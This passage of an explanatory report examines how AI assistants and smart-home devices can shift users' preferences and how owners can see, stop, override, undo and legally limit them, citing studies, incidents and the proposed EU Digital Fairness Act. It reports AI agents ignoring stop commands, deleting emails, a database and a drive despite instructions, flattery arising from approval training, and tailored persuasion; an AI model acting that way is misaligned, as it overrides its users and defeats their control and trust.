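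These invented examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the system knows every set of preferences a person could have. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people can usually help friends whose wishes change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

### What training on approval does to the assistant

Chat assistants offer a partial test of this reasoning, because developers train them on people's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small language model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to AI responses in 2023. Almost two years later, 530 of those people talked to the two trained versions, the original model, and one that had only a description of the user, without knowing which was which.

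People preferred the two trained versions. Another AI model scored the conversations on a ten-point scale, rating the trained versions 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after controlling for response length and the other traits measured. Being specific raised ratings about twice as much, so people were also rewarding useful answers.

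The differences are small, but they show that training on approval can make an assistant more flattering without anyone intending it. They don't show whether the flattery then changes the user, though it might entrench her existing views. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic for three to five minutes with an OpenAI model instructed to take one side. People found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no such benefit, and introverts rated an introverted model as less trustworthy. An assistant that learns from ratings could therefore learn to agree with its user, which would be more like Bob's lock-in than his conversion.

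### A month of talking to an AI

The most direct evidence of a preference shift in people comes from a trial that academic researchers ran with OpenAI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues and, separately, to a human.

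| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% and 43.2% | 82.6% and 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% and 34.4% | 80.5% and 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% and 19.0% | 83.1% and 81.6% |

In the personal group, the share who would choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points. Participants could say yes to both AI and a human, so this doesn't mean that 11.6% of the group came to prefer AI to people. After the month, far more of the group would still choose a human than AI. The non-personal group hardly changed, so using ChatGPT every day wasn't enough to cause the shift.

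Before the month began, 31.6% of the personal group were willing to choose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large if the groups were of similar size. Dropout may be the cause, since 2,539 people enrolled and the results cover only 981. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have left the personal group, leaving people who were unusually open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, and the increase was still clearly larger in the personal and open-ended groups, but this adjustment can't fully correct for who dropped out. They also measured what people said they would do, not whom they turned to.

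In two shorter experiments in the same paper, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then assigned, largely at random, to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But their participant counts show that 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the stranger group initially wanted an AI, and that this share then rose by about two points in the AI group and fell by about 17 points in the stranger group. Most of the difference between the groups came from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again.

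Ordinary learning could explain much of this. People who talked to a stranger found them less judgmental than expected, and people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than expected. Revising an opinion after trying something is usually sensible. The longer-term worry is that people will have many more chances to revise their opinion in the AI's favour, because an AI is always available and a sympathetic person often isn't.

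### Changed decisions, unchanged ratings

An experiment on investment advice suggests that a provider could miss its assistant's unwanted influence on users even if it asks them what they think of the assistant. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers removed the companies' names and chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible. They also decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, regardless of what the participant thought.

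For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and to details such as their age, but did not change its recommendation or the evidence behind it. Of the 120 people who heard the tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the other 120. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (plausible range 1.2 to 3.4 times). Matching the AI's style of speech to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions.

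Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, intelligence and the quality of its responses. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable difference on any measure between people who heard tailored arguments and people who didn't. Those who heard tailored arguments did report feeling more influenced, but a provider that surveyed only satisfaction and trust would have missed the influence.

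A participant can change her decision without changing her preferences. She may have wanted the same mix of growth and safety throughout and only changed her mind about which stock offered it. Since several rankings were reasonable, the experiment also doesn't show that anyone made a worse choice. Tailoring doesn't always work, either. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages written for a particular reader persuaded no better than general ones, and larger studies in which facts and the model's training mattered more than tailoring.

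### What stayed the same over 22 months

PRISM-X provides some evidence that people's preferences about AI are stable. In November 2023, participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their own statements, and 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. If heavy use quickly changed what people wanted from AI, more of them should have disagreed with their earlier statements.

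The 92% probably overstates the stability somewhat. People who see their own words may agree with them to stay consistent, and when Kirk and colleagues let participants edit the statements, 46.8% did. The average edit was small, at about 121 characters, but long enough to add a sentence. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. They may have wanted more personalisation because they had used it, or because it had improved.

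These results don't contradict the month-long trial, because PRISM-X asked what people want from AI, while Shi and colleagues asked who people take their problems to. A woman could still want honest and concise answers from AI, as she did in 2023, and have begun to take her problems to it instead of her sister. PRISM-X also had no comparison group of people who avoided AI, so it can't show what would have happened to its participants' preferences without AI.

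### Would a thermostat have the same effect?

These experiments with people all used chat assistants, and the earlier simulations concerned recommendation feeds. None tested a thermostat, a bed, a wearable or an automatic shopping service. The heating trials described earlier studied how people lived with different controls, but not whether living at a certain temperature changed the temperature they wanted.

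Household devices can change what people experience and which options are easy to choose, even though most can't argue with their users or flatter them. Carroll and colleagues describe how this could change what someone wants, using a cooperative cooking game in which a robot shares a kitchen with a human player who likes delivering finished soups. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who enjoyed handling onions would have more to enjoy than one who enjoyed deliveries. If people come to like whatever they do often, a robot that maximises the player's enjoyment can, without saying anything, block the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions, which she then grows to like handling.

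A shopping assistant that always puts the same sweetened coffee in the basket might change what its user wants, as might a bed that warms up every night. Both examples assume that people come to like what they get used to. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, particularly if they had no strong preference beforehand. It is less clear whether this also happens when a device chooses for them.

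Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers' thermostats to drift slowly up, drift slowly down or stay the same over a winter. In spring, each volunteer would set the temperature of an unfamiliar room using a dial with no numbers. If those whose homes had drifted up chose warmer rooms than those whose homes had drifted down, the thermostats would have changed what people wanted. The volunteers could then look at a record of the drift and say whether they minded. The researchers would need the volunteers' consent beforehand, without revealing which way each thermostat would move.

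### Limits on influence, and who sets the baseline

If devices can't avoid influencing their users, designers could try to limit how and how much they do it. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should judge an AI system by how people's preferences develop while they use it. Those preferences should remain coherent and rest on sound information, people should endorse them on reflection, and manipulation should be kept within bounds. The creeping thermostat fails at least the endorsement condition as long as its owner doesn't know about the drift, because she can't endorse a change she is unaware of.

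Measuring how far a device has shifted someone's preferences requires comparing them with what she would have come to want otherwise. Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline what would happen if the system did nothing, but they admit that this is hard to define in practice. In their clickbait example, "doing nothing" means showing ordinary news, because they expected a simple recommender to do that by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

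The choice of baseline can decide whether a device complies with a limit on changing its user's preferences. Suppose a rule forbids a thermostat from changing its owner's preferred temperature by more than 2°C, and she now prefers 21.5°C. Compared with a factory schedule of 20°C, the shift is 1.5°C and the thermostat complies. Compared with the 18°C she was used to with her old one, the shift is 3.5°C and it breaks the rule. If the baseline is no heating at all, nobody could say what she would prefer.

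The provider would most likely choose the baseline, since it writes the software and holds the data. But a provider that earns more when users want certain things, as a shop might, has a reason to pick a baseline that makes its influence look small. A regulator or standards body would be more independent, but a single baseline for everyone would suit some homes poorly.

The owner could choose the baseline herself when she installs the device. People seem to want a say. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74.2 out of 100 when it was based on what they had told the system, and 52.5 when it was based on what the system had inferred. Inferences from physical responses, which wearables and smart beds rely on, were among the least acceptable. But an owner who fixes her baseline on the first day may end up like Alice, bound by an instruction she no longer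 agrees with. If she can change it at any time, a device that has already shifted her preferences will also have influenced the new baseline.

A further difficulty is that, in Kanwal and Tran's view, people form preferences partly through the tools they use, and no system that structures how people interact is neutral. If so, the owner's taste for 18°C came partly from her old thermostat, and there is no untouched preference to return to. A provider could still leave a feature off in some randomly chosen homes and compare what people want after a year. This would measure the feature's average effect, but it wouldn't show how much the feature had changed any particular owner's preferences.

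## Why is control hard to take back, and which designs help?

Suppose an owner finds that her thermostat has drifted to 22°C and doesn't want it there. To take back control, she has to find out what the thermostat did, stop it, undo what it has learned and, if all that fails, heat the house without it. A product can make any one of these steps difficult even if it handles the others well.

Wang and colleagues' collection of 695 incidents includes many ways people lost control of software that acted for them. The software had low autonomy in 453 incidents, meaning the user took part in each step, and high autonomy in the other 242, meaning it led while the user only delegated, approved or watched. An incident can involve several of the 12 types of failure, seven of which directly concern what a user could see, stop or undo.

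| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system did more than the user had asked (boundary violation) | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had an effect | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system (insufficient control) | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| The user saw the problem too late to prevent it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
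| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could properly undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| The user couldn't tell what the system was doing (limited visibility) | 19 | 19 | 38 |

These counts don't measure how often each failure happens in use. Nobody knows how many times people used the same products without trouble, so 81 incidents could reflect a common fault or a very rare one. The collection also contains only failures that somebody noticed and made public. The low figure for limited visibility is therefore hard to interpret, because a user who can't see what a device did may have nothing to report.

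Wang and colleagues also checked 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the remaining records were similar, the search missed about 230 in all. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so comparing them with the others partly compares newer products with older ones. Still, it makes sense that 54 of the 60 problems that users noticed too late occurred at high autonomy, since an agent can finish several steps before anyone looks.

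### Seeing what the device did

In 2018, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a private conversation between a Portland woman and her husband and sent it to one of his employees. The couple found out only when the employee told them. Wang and colleagues class this as a low-autonomy incident, although the couple didn't know the speaker was doing anything.

An action log is a record of what a device did, when and why. The reason matters most, because an owner can already feel that the heating is on. With an entry such as "Heating on at 5:40 because you usually come home at six", she can see which assumption was wrong. If the log also shows the previous setting, she knows what to go back to.

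The evidence for logs is indirect. Seymour ran a six-week home trial of a tool that showed people the data their devices were sending and let them restrict it. Participants' preferences changed during the trial, and he concluded that people can learn about privacy problems at home and solve them together if they have the right resources. But the tool didn't show what actions the devices took. Being in a trial also gives people a reason to look that ordinary owners don't have. Many of the Nest owners described earlier had stopped looking at their schedule or energy history.

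A device could keep routine actions in the log and alert its owner only when it spends money, sends information out of the home or does something the owner can't reverse. Notifying the owner of every action wouldn't solve the problem, since residents in the room-prediction trial ignored nearly all the messages they received. With selective alerts, the couple in Portland would have learned of the recording at once, though still too late to keep it from the employee.

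### Stopping it

In Germany in 2017, another Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

Something similar happened to a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Her agent, built on software called OpenClaw, began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues point out that people who regained control usually did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions.

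The obvious remedy is a manual control on the device. The OOLER, which changes the temperature of a bed, has buttons for power, warmer and cooler. According to Sleepme's *OOLER Sleep System & Bluetooth*, owners can use these without connecting a phone, and need the app only for extras such as schedules and bedtime reminders. A button on the speaker wouldn't have helped the German owner, because he wasn't there to press it. He needed a second way to cut the power from a distance, such as a remote-controlled plug that didn't depend on Alexa.

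A manual control also has to keep working after automation is installed. *Smart homes, control and energy management* (Hargreaves, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues) describes a retired British couple, Henry and Louise, with a new heating system. When Louise felt too hot, she turned down the valve on a radiator, as she always had, but the room didn't respond as before. Henry had grouped the two radiators in their large living room during installation, so the software kept them synchronized. The couple later appear to have ungrouped them so that each valve worked independently again.

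### Limits the software can't argue with

An owner can also try to prevent an action by forbidding it in advance, but this can fail. The company founder whose coding agent deleted his production database had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one more input to the agent's decision, so a real limit has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't access.

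Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, built such a boundary for Home Assistant, free software that people can run on their own computer to control devices from many makers. They gave a language-model agent a short list of permitted tools and a temporary digital key, which an authorised user could cancel at any moment in the settings. When they asked the agent for information from a part of the system it wasn't allowed to enter, it tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. This was a brief check by the people who built the boundary, in a home with no critical devices, but it shows the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it unable to do it.

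A spending limit can work the same way if the bank or card company enforces it. A $20 limit would have blocked the $31 egg order, however Operator interpreted its instructions. But a per-purchase limit lets small mistakes through. The household that received too much coffee never paid more than $20 at a time, so only a limit on the yearly total could have caught the problem. No experiment described here tested spending limits on household purchases, so the case for them rests on how they work.

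### Making a manual change last

Suppose a resident switches on a fan, and a rule switches it off a minute later because the room is below 24°C. She can override the rule, but this is useless if the override lasts only a minute. The usual remedy is to suspend the automation for a while after any manual change.

A reader of the technology site Hackaday described an off-grid cabin where every device has its own pause, so a manual change holds for a suitable time before the rules take over again. He reported that nothing gets stuck on and that he rarely has to adjust anything by hand. He is one enthusiast who wrote the rules himself, so his experience shows that the idea can work, but not that most people would find it easy.

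Another family in the trial that included Henry and Louise provides a better example. They had a grandmother staying in December who liked warm rooms. Shortly after nine one evening, when the bedroom's daytime schedule ended, somebody turned her radiator up to 20°C by hand. It stayed at that setting overnight and the schedule resumed in the morning, without anyone having to open the app or remember to change anything back.

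The length of the pause can cause trouble. On one Siemens thermostat, a manual change lasts only until the schedule moves to its next mode. If that happens in ten minutes, a resident who wants an hour of warmth gets only ten minutes. In the price trial described earlier, the thermostats that held a manual setting for an hour left more residents confused about what the software was learning. A display that reads "21°C until 10 p.m." would deal with at least the first problem.

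A device can avoid some of these conflicts by suggesting a rule instead of adopting it. Hackaday describes TaraHome, a hobbyist's addition to Home Assistant that watches for repeated actions, such as dimming the lights whenever a film starts, and asks whether to automate them. The user knows that the rule exists because she approved it. Some Nest owners, by contrast, did not know that their thermostats had schedules. If nobody reads the suggestions, nothing changes, which is harmless for lights but not for heating in a cold house. A user who approves a suggestion carelessly may also get a bad rule that runs every day.

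### Undoing the action and the lesson

Some actions can't be undone. While clearing one project's stored files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't simply add an undo button afterwards, because whether an action can be reversed depends on what it left intact.

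Household actions vary widely in how easily users can reverse them. A lamp is easy to switch back. A shop may accept a return, and Amazon also gives customers 24 hours to cancel an automatic purchase. Nobody can take back insulin that a pump has delivered, or a recording that somebody has already heard. Actions like these need a delay or a confirmation step beforehand.

A device that learns from its user also needs a way to undo what it has learned. The thermostat in the earlier example moves its setpoint 20% of the way towards each override. If its owner likes 20°C but asks for 23°C once, while she has a fever, the setpoint rises to 20.6°C. When she corrects it to 20°C by hand, it falls only to 20.48°C, because the software treats her correction as one more piece of evidence. She would have to correct it nine times to bring it within a tenth of a degree of 20°C. A button that deleted the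 23°C request from the record would restore the original setpoint in one step.

The "boost" button in the price trial kept the system from learning from exceptions, but only if residents knew in advance that the occasion was one. A button that deletes a specific thing the system has learned would also help residents who realise a week later that the occasion was an exception.

### Does teaching a device give people control?

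If users chose what a device learned, they might have less to undo. In *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents* (2022), Sieger, Hermann and colleagues tested how it feels to teach a device in this way. They invited 30 people to a laboratory flat and told them they would be teaching it to recognise activities. Each person did three everyday activities, such as reading or making tea, and used an app to record when each began and ended. Then they repeated one of the activities, and a light came on.

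The flat's motion sensors were fake and the experimenter had switched on the light, so the flat had learned nothing. Yet on a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of how controllable AI is rose from 4.67 to 5.33, and their rating of how well they understood AI rose from 4.33 to 5.20. Their rating of how controllable smart homes are hardly changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. In interviews, several people asked how they would control the home once it had finished learning, which the training had not made clear.

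Sieger and colleagues warn that a company could misuse the feeling of control that training gives people to win trust for a system that doesn't deserve it. Their experiment supports this, since people felt more in control of AI after training a system that didn't exist. The study also had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from spending a pleasant hour in an unfamiliar flat. Training may well improve a real device, but a provider would have to show this by measuring what users can do, such as how quickly they can correct a mistake.

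People's willingness to teach a home depends on the purpose. Many of the 30 people would spend little time teaching functions that only added comfort, but nearly all would spend much longer on a system that helped an older relative live at home. In an earlier online survey, 303 people watched animated videos of two ways to train a home. They rated telling the home when it was right or wrong as slightly more controllable than naming each activity for it (3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.66). This surprised the researchers, who had expected naming activities to be clearer.

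### Attention and skill

People who have stopped paying attention to a device find it harder to manage without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for trouble and step in when it comes. But people find it hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails, and they lose skills they don't practise. As a result, they are poorly prepared to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

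The collection of incidents includes the death of a Tesla driver in 2016. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

Newer evidence also concerns attention more than skill. In Anthropic's study, the testers who checked a coding agent's requests caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The closest parallel at home is the Nest owners who stopped checking their schedules. None of these studies measured whether people got worse at heating a house, planning their shopping or working out a dose of insulin by hand.

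The last of these matters most. When the maker of an insulin pump tells customers to turn off automatic dosing because of a fault, as Tandem did in 2025, they need preset doses that still suit them and have to notice rising glucose themselves. Bainbridge's argument suggests that they should practise this occasionally while the pump works, with a clinician's advice. A household could also run its heating by hand for a day each autumn, which would at least show whether anyone still knows how. This precaution is easy to take, but it hasn't been tested as a remedy.

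### When the provider's service stops

Even a skilled and attentive owner can lose control of a device if its controls depend on a distant computer. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault disrupted a group of data centres in Virginia belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours. On the East Coast it began at 2:48 a.m., when most people were in bed.

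Some of those beds used Eight Sleep's Pod, a connected mattress cover that heats and cools its user. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds were stuck on full heat and others in a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers. News reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe the beds as having no offline mode. Neither the covers nor their inferences about anyone's sleep were at fault.

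Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised and promised to make the product "outage-proof". Within days, the company began shipping a mode that lets the app reach the bed over Bluetooth. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that users in this mode can turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base.

This is a real improvement, but owners still depend on Eight Sleep. The company's blog says the new mode "kicks in automatically when systems are down". Eight Sleep's fuller account, *Making the Pod outage-proof*, says this happens when a bed has been without Wi-Fi for five minutes. In a cloud outage like the one in October, the company's staff have to enable the mode for the affected beds. The owner also needs a working phone with the app, while a button on the bed would not require one.

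A provider can also withdraw its service permanently. On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat. Owners could no longer control the thermostats by phone or receive software updates, but they could still set the temperature and schedule on the device. First-generation Nests were by then up to 14 years old. Some boilers last longer than that, so a heating control that depended entirely on its provider could fail long before the boiler does.

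Where a device stores its settings affects how well it works offline. The Siemens thermostat gets its schedule from the cloud, so it stays in "Comfort" mode whenever it has no connection. This is much safer than no heating, but the owner pays to keep the house warm while she is asleep or out. If the thermostat kept a copy of the last schedule, she might not notice the outage.

Most agents built on language models run on a provider's computers, which adds another dependence. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez recommend running a model at home so that the agent works offline, but they ran out of memory when they tried this with their larger models. Agents may not be much help in an outage anyway. On difficult everyday commands, the best model scored 89.9% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing commands. On 25 tests of failures, such as power cuts, cloud outages and disagreeing sensors,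 the best score was 48.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The models tested were inexpensive, and newer ones may do better, but for now these results give owners little reason to rely on an agent when a home's other systems fail.

### Residents without the main account

In another of the British homes that Hargreaves and colleagues studied, a semi-retired engineer called John ran the heating system, and his wife Jane left it to him. She had some influence, since one of the first schedules he set up gave her the warm towels she liked in the morning. But she worried about having to manage the system without him, and told the researchers, "If anything happened to John I would be in deep trouble."

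John went out while his pregnant daughter and five-year-old granddaughter were visiting, and came back to a note that read, "Please put the heating on because I'm freezing!" They may have thought they couldn't override the system, or not dared to interfere with it. In Henry and Louise's house, Louise had been in charge of the heating before the installation, and Henry hadn't known how to use it. Henry configured the new system, and Louise said she felt she had lost control.

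These four homes come from an early stage of the trial of commercial systems described earlier, so they don't independently confirm its findings. But they show how control can move to one person without anybody intending it. The installer needs somebody to set up the account, the most interested person volunteers, and everyone else then has to ask that person.

The same arrangement is dangerous if the account holder wants to frighten or control somebody. Domestic abuse services have reported cases of people using connected locks, thermostats, speakers and cameras to harass a partner, sometimes after moving out. A woman whose heating keeps switching off may not know whether the system is faulty, has made a wrong inference or is under her former husband's control. She may also have no right to remove him from an account that he opened. In the heating trials, the room-prediction system revealed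 one partner's movements to the other even in an ordinary couple, but the trials weren't about abuse and can't show how common it is.

Shared accounts can help if each adult has her own login and can see who else has access. They don't help a person whose partner forbids her to use them or who doesn't know the account exists, so a control on the device that nobody can lock remotely is still important. The person living in the home also needs a way to reset the device and remove everyone else's access. Designers have to make this hard for a burglar or an abusive visitor to exploit, for example by requiring physical access and a waiting period for locks and cameras.

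Action logs make the problem harder. An owner can use a record of every time the hall light came on to check what the device did, but a jealous partner can use it to see when somebody came home. A log could give the reason for an action without naming the person or room that triggered it, and delete old entries after a few weeks, though this would make some faults harder to trace.

### A test for one device

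An assessor could test a thermostat, bed or shopping assistant in an ordinary home over about ten days. She would need the account holder and a second adult who has no account and has never used the device. The time limits below are judgements about what is reasonable, not research findings.

| What to check | What the assessor does | The device passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Lets it run for a week, then picks three actions it started itself | The account holder can find out what it did, when and why for all three within two minutes |
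| Stopping | Asks the second adult to stop it during an action, without a phone | It stops within ten seconds and stays stopped until somebody restarts it |
| Overriding | Changes a setting by hand ten minutes before the next scheduled change | It shows how long the manual change will last, and keeps to that |
| Undoing | Makes an unusual change, waits until the device has learned from it, then reverses it | One step restores both the setting and the earlier schedule, and both are unchanged the next day |
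| Limiting | Sets a spending limit and gives the software an order that exceeds it | The payment fails, whatever instructions the software has |
| Managing without it | Disconnects it from the internet for 24 hours | The second adult can turn it on and off and adjust it by hand, without the provider's help |
| Sharing | Asks the account holder to change a setting from outside the home | The second adult can see who changed it and can change it back |

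The 24 hours are deliberately longer than the AWS outage. The assessor should skip the spending-limit check for a device that can't buy anything, but every device should otherwise have to pass every check. A good log doesn't help somebody who can't turn off the heat, and an average score would hide that failure.

Medical devices need a different procedure because stopping an insulin pump can injure its user. The assessor should test the pump on a bench with simulated glucose readings. To pass, the pump would have to switch to a fallback that a clinician has approved for that user, sound an alarm, and show in plain words what to do next.

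## What does the law require of devices that decide for their users?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically for devices that act on inferred needs. Older laws on contracts, payments, privacy and product safety each cover part of what these devices do. The EU has also proposed rules for software that makes purchases, and two international bodies have written model rules, which have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

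| Status | Instrument | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force, EU | Consumer Rights Directive | Applied since 2014 | Online orders, returns, goods nobody ordered |
| In force, EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Applied since 2018 | Health data, automated decisions |
| In force, EU | AI Act, Article 5 | Applied since February 2025 | Harmful manipulation by AI |
| In force, EU | Data Act | Applied since September 2025 | Access to data from connected devices |
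| In force, US | Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (state law) and E-SIGN Act (federal) | 1999 and 2000 | Contracts made by software |
| In force, Washington State | My Health My Data Act | Applied since March 2024 | Health data, including inferences |
| Model rules | UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting | 2024 | Contracts made by software |
| Model rules | European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants | 2025 | Assistants that buy for consumers |
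| Proposal, EU | Digital Fairness Act | 11 November 2026 | Unfair commercial practices, including by shopping agents |

### Whose order is it?

If a coffee machine orders a pack that nobody in the household wanted, the order is probably a valid contract in the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

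The uniform act lets people escape some mistakes. If a woman types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused. But this rule covers her own errors in dealing with somebody else's software, so it doesn't clearly help her when her own assistant orders 11 packs.

In the EU, national law decides whether a contract exists, but the Consumer Rights Directive sets conditions for online orders. A shop that uses an order button must label it with words such as "order with obligation to pay", or the order doesn't bind the customer. In January 2019, a Munich appeal court applied these rules to Amazon's Dash button, a small physical button that reordered one product. It found that the button broke German consumer law because it lacked the required wording and didn't show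 customers the price and product before they pressed it. An automatic reorder involves no button press, so it is harder to say when the customer should see this information.

Under the model law of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the seller can't rely on an action if the seller knew, or should have known, that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it.

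This exception would help with an obvious error, such as an order of 400 packs for a family of three. It would rarely help a household that gets 12 packs of coffee a year and drinks nine, because an outside shop can't see that the coffee is piling up. A seller that also runs the device might know more, for example if the household had skipped several deliveries. The model law doesn't settle whether the user can recover her money from the device's provider.

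The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, starts from a similar position in its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. An assistant's acts generally count as the consumer's own. Its supplier has duties to the consumer, including giving her ways to keep control of the assistant and disclosing conflicts of interest. Under either set of rules, the loss from an ordinary unwanted order therefore falls first on the person whose device placed it.

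### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has banned misleading and aggressive selling since 2005, and add specific rules for digital markets. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarises an earlier paper in which the law professor Christoph Busch urged the Commission to cover AI agents, because rules that assume a human buyer could be out of date from the start.

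The proposal defines an automated system as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as making contracts, without needing a person to intervene. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, this would include software that reorders household supplies unprompted. The Czech trade magazine CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports the view of another firm, Bristows, that the definition could also include simpler tools that follow fixed rules. A device doesn't have to use AI to be covered, and it remains covered even if the user approves every purchase.

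Article 26 deals with the autonomy level. The first time a consumer uses such a system, she would have to choose actively between three settings:

- confirming every contract the system proposes
- confirming only some contracts, based on criteria she sets, such as a maximum price
- confirming none, so that the system buys by itself.

The business offering the system would have to give the consumer a lasting record of her choice, such as an email, and let her change it at any time. When the system asks for confirmation, it would first have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. The consumer would keep her ordinary consumer rights even if she chose full autonomy.

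If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the system must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting she chose. An assistant allowed to make purchases below €25 without confirmation could buy a €20 pack of coffee by itself, but not if the coffee brand had paid the provider to suggest it. According to CIOtrends, Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal. The duty to disclose is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

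The wording leaves two commercially important questions open. CIOtrends reports that Bristows is unsure whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" the contract. The other question is whether a shop's own assistant always has a conflict of interest. William Fry thinks it might, because the proposal's introductory text mentions assistants that favour a merchant's products. If it does, Amazon could no longer let Auto Buy order Amazon's own stock in the EU with only one approval at the start.

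Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't give consumers the same choice over an agent that took out a loan or an insurance policy. Article 27 covers purchases in which both buyer and seller use automated systems. The seller could then supply the required information in machine-readable form and leave out the order button, as long as the consumer later got a confirmation she could understand. This would remove the problem the Munich court found with the Dash button, but the consumer would see the details only after the purchase.

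Article 2 of the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake, such as misreading an instruction.

### Penalties, status and the reliance on users

Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with two-thirds of the EU's population, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). CIOtrends reports an exception for small and medium-sized firms. In coordinated cross-border cases led by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million where turnover is unknown, according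 to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Fines don't reimburse consumers, but consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could bring their own claims, as they can under the present directive. Article 34 would help them by letting courts order a company to disclose how an online practice works, subject to trade secret protection. Few people will sue over €20, so this would matter mainly in claims that consumer organisations bring for many people at once.

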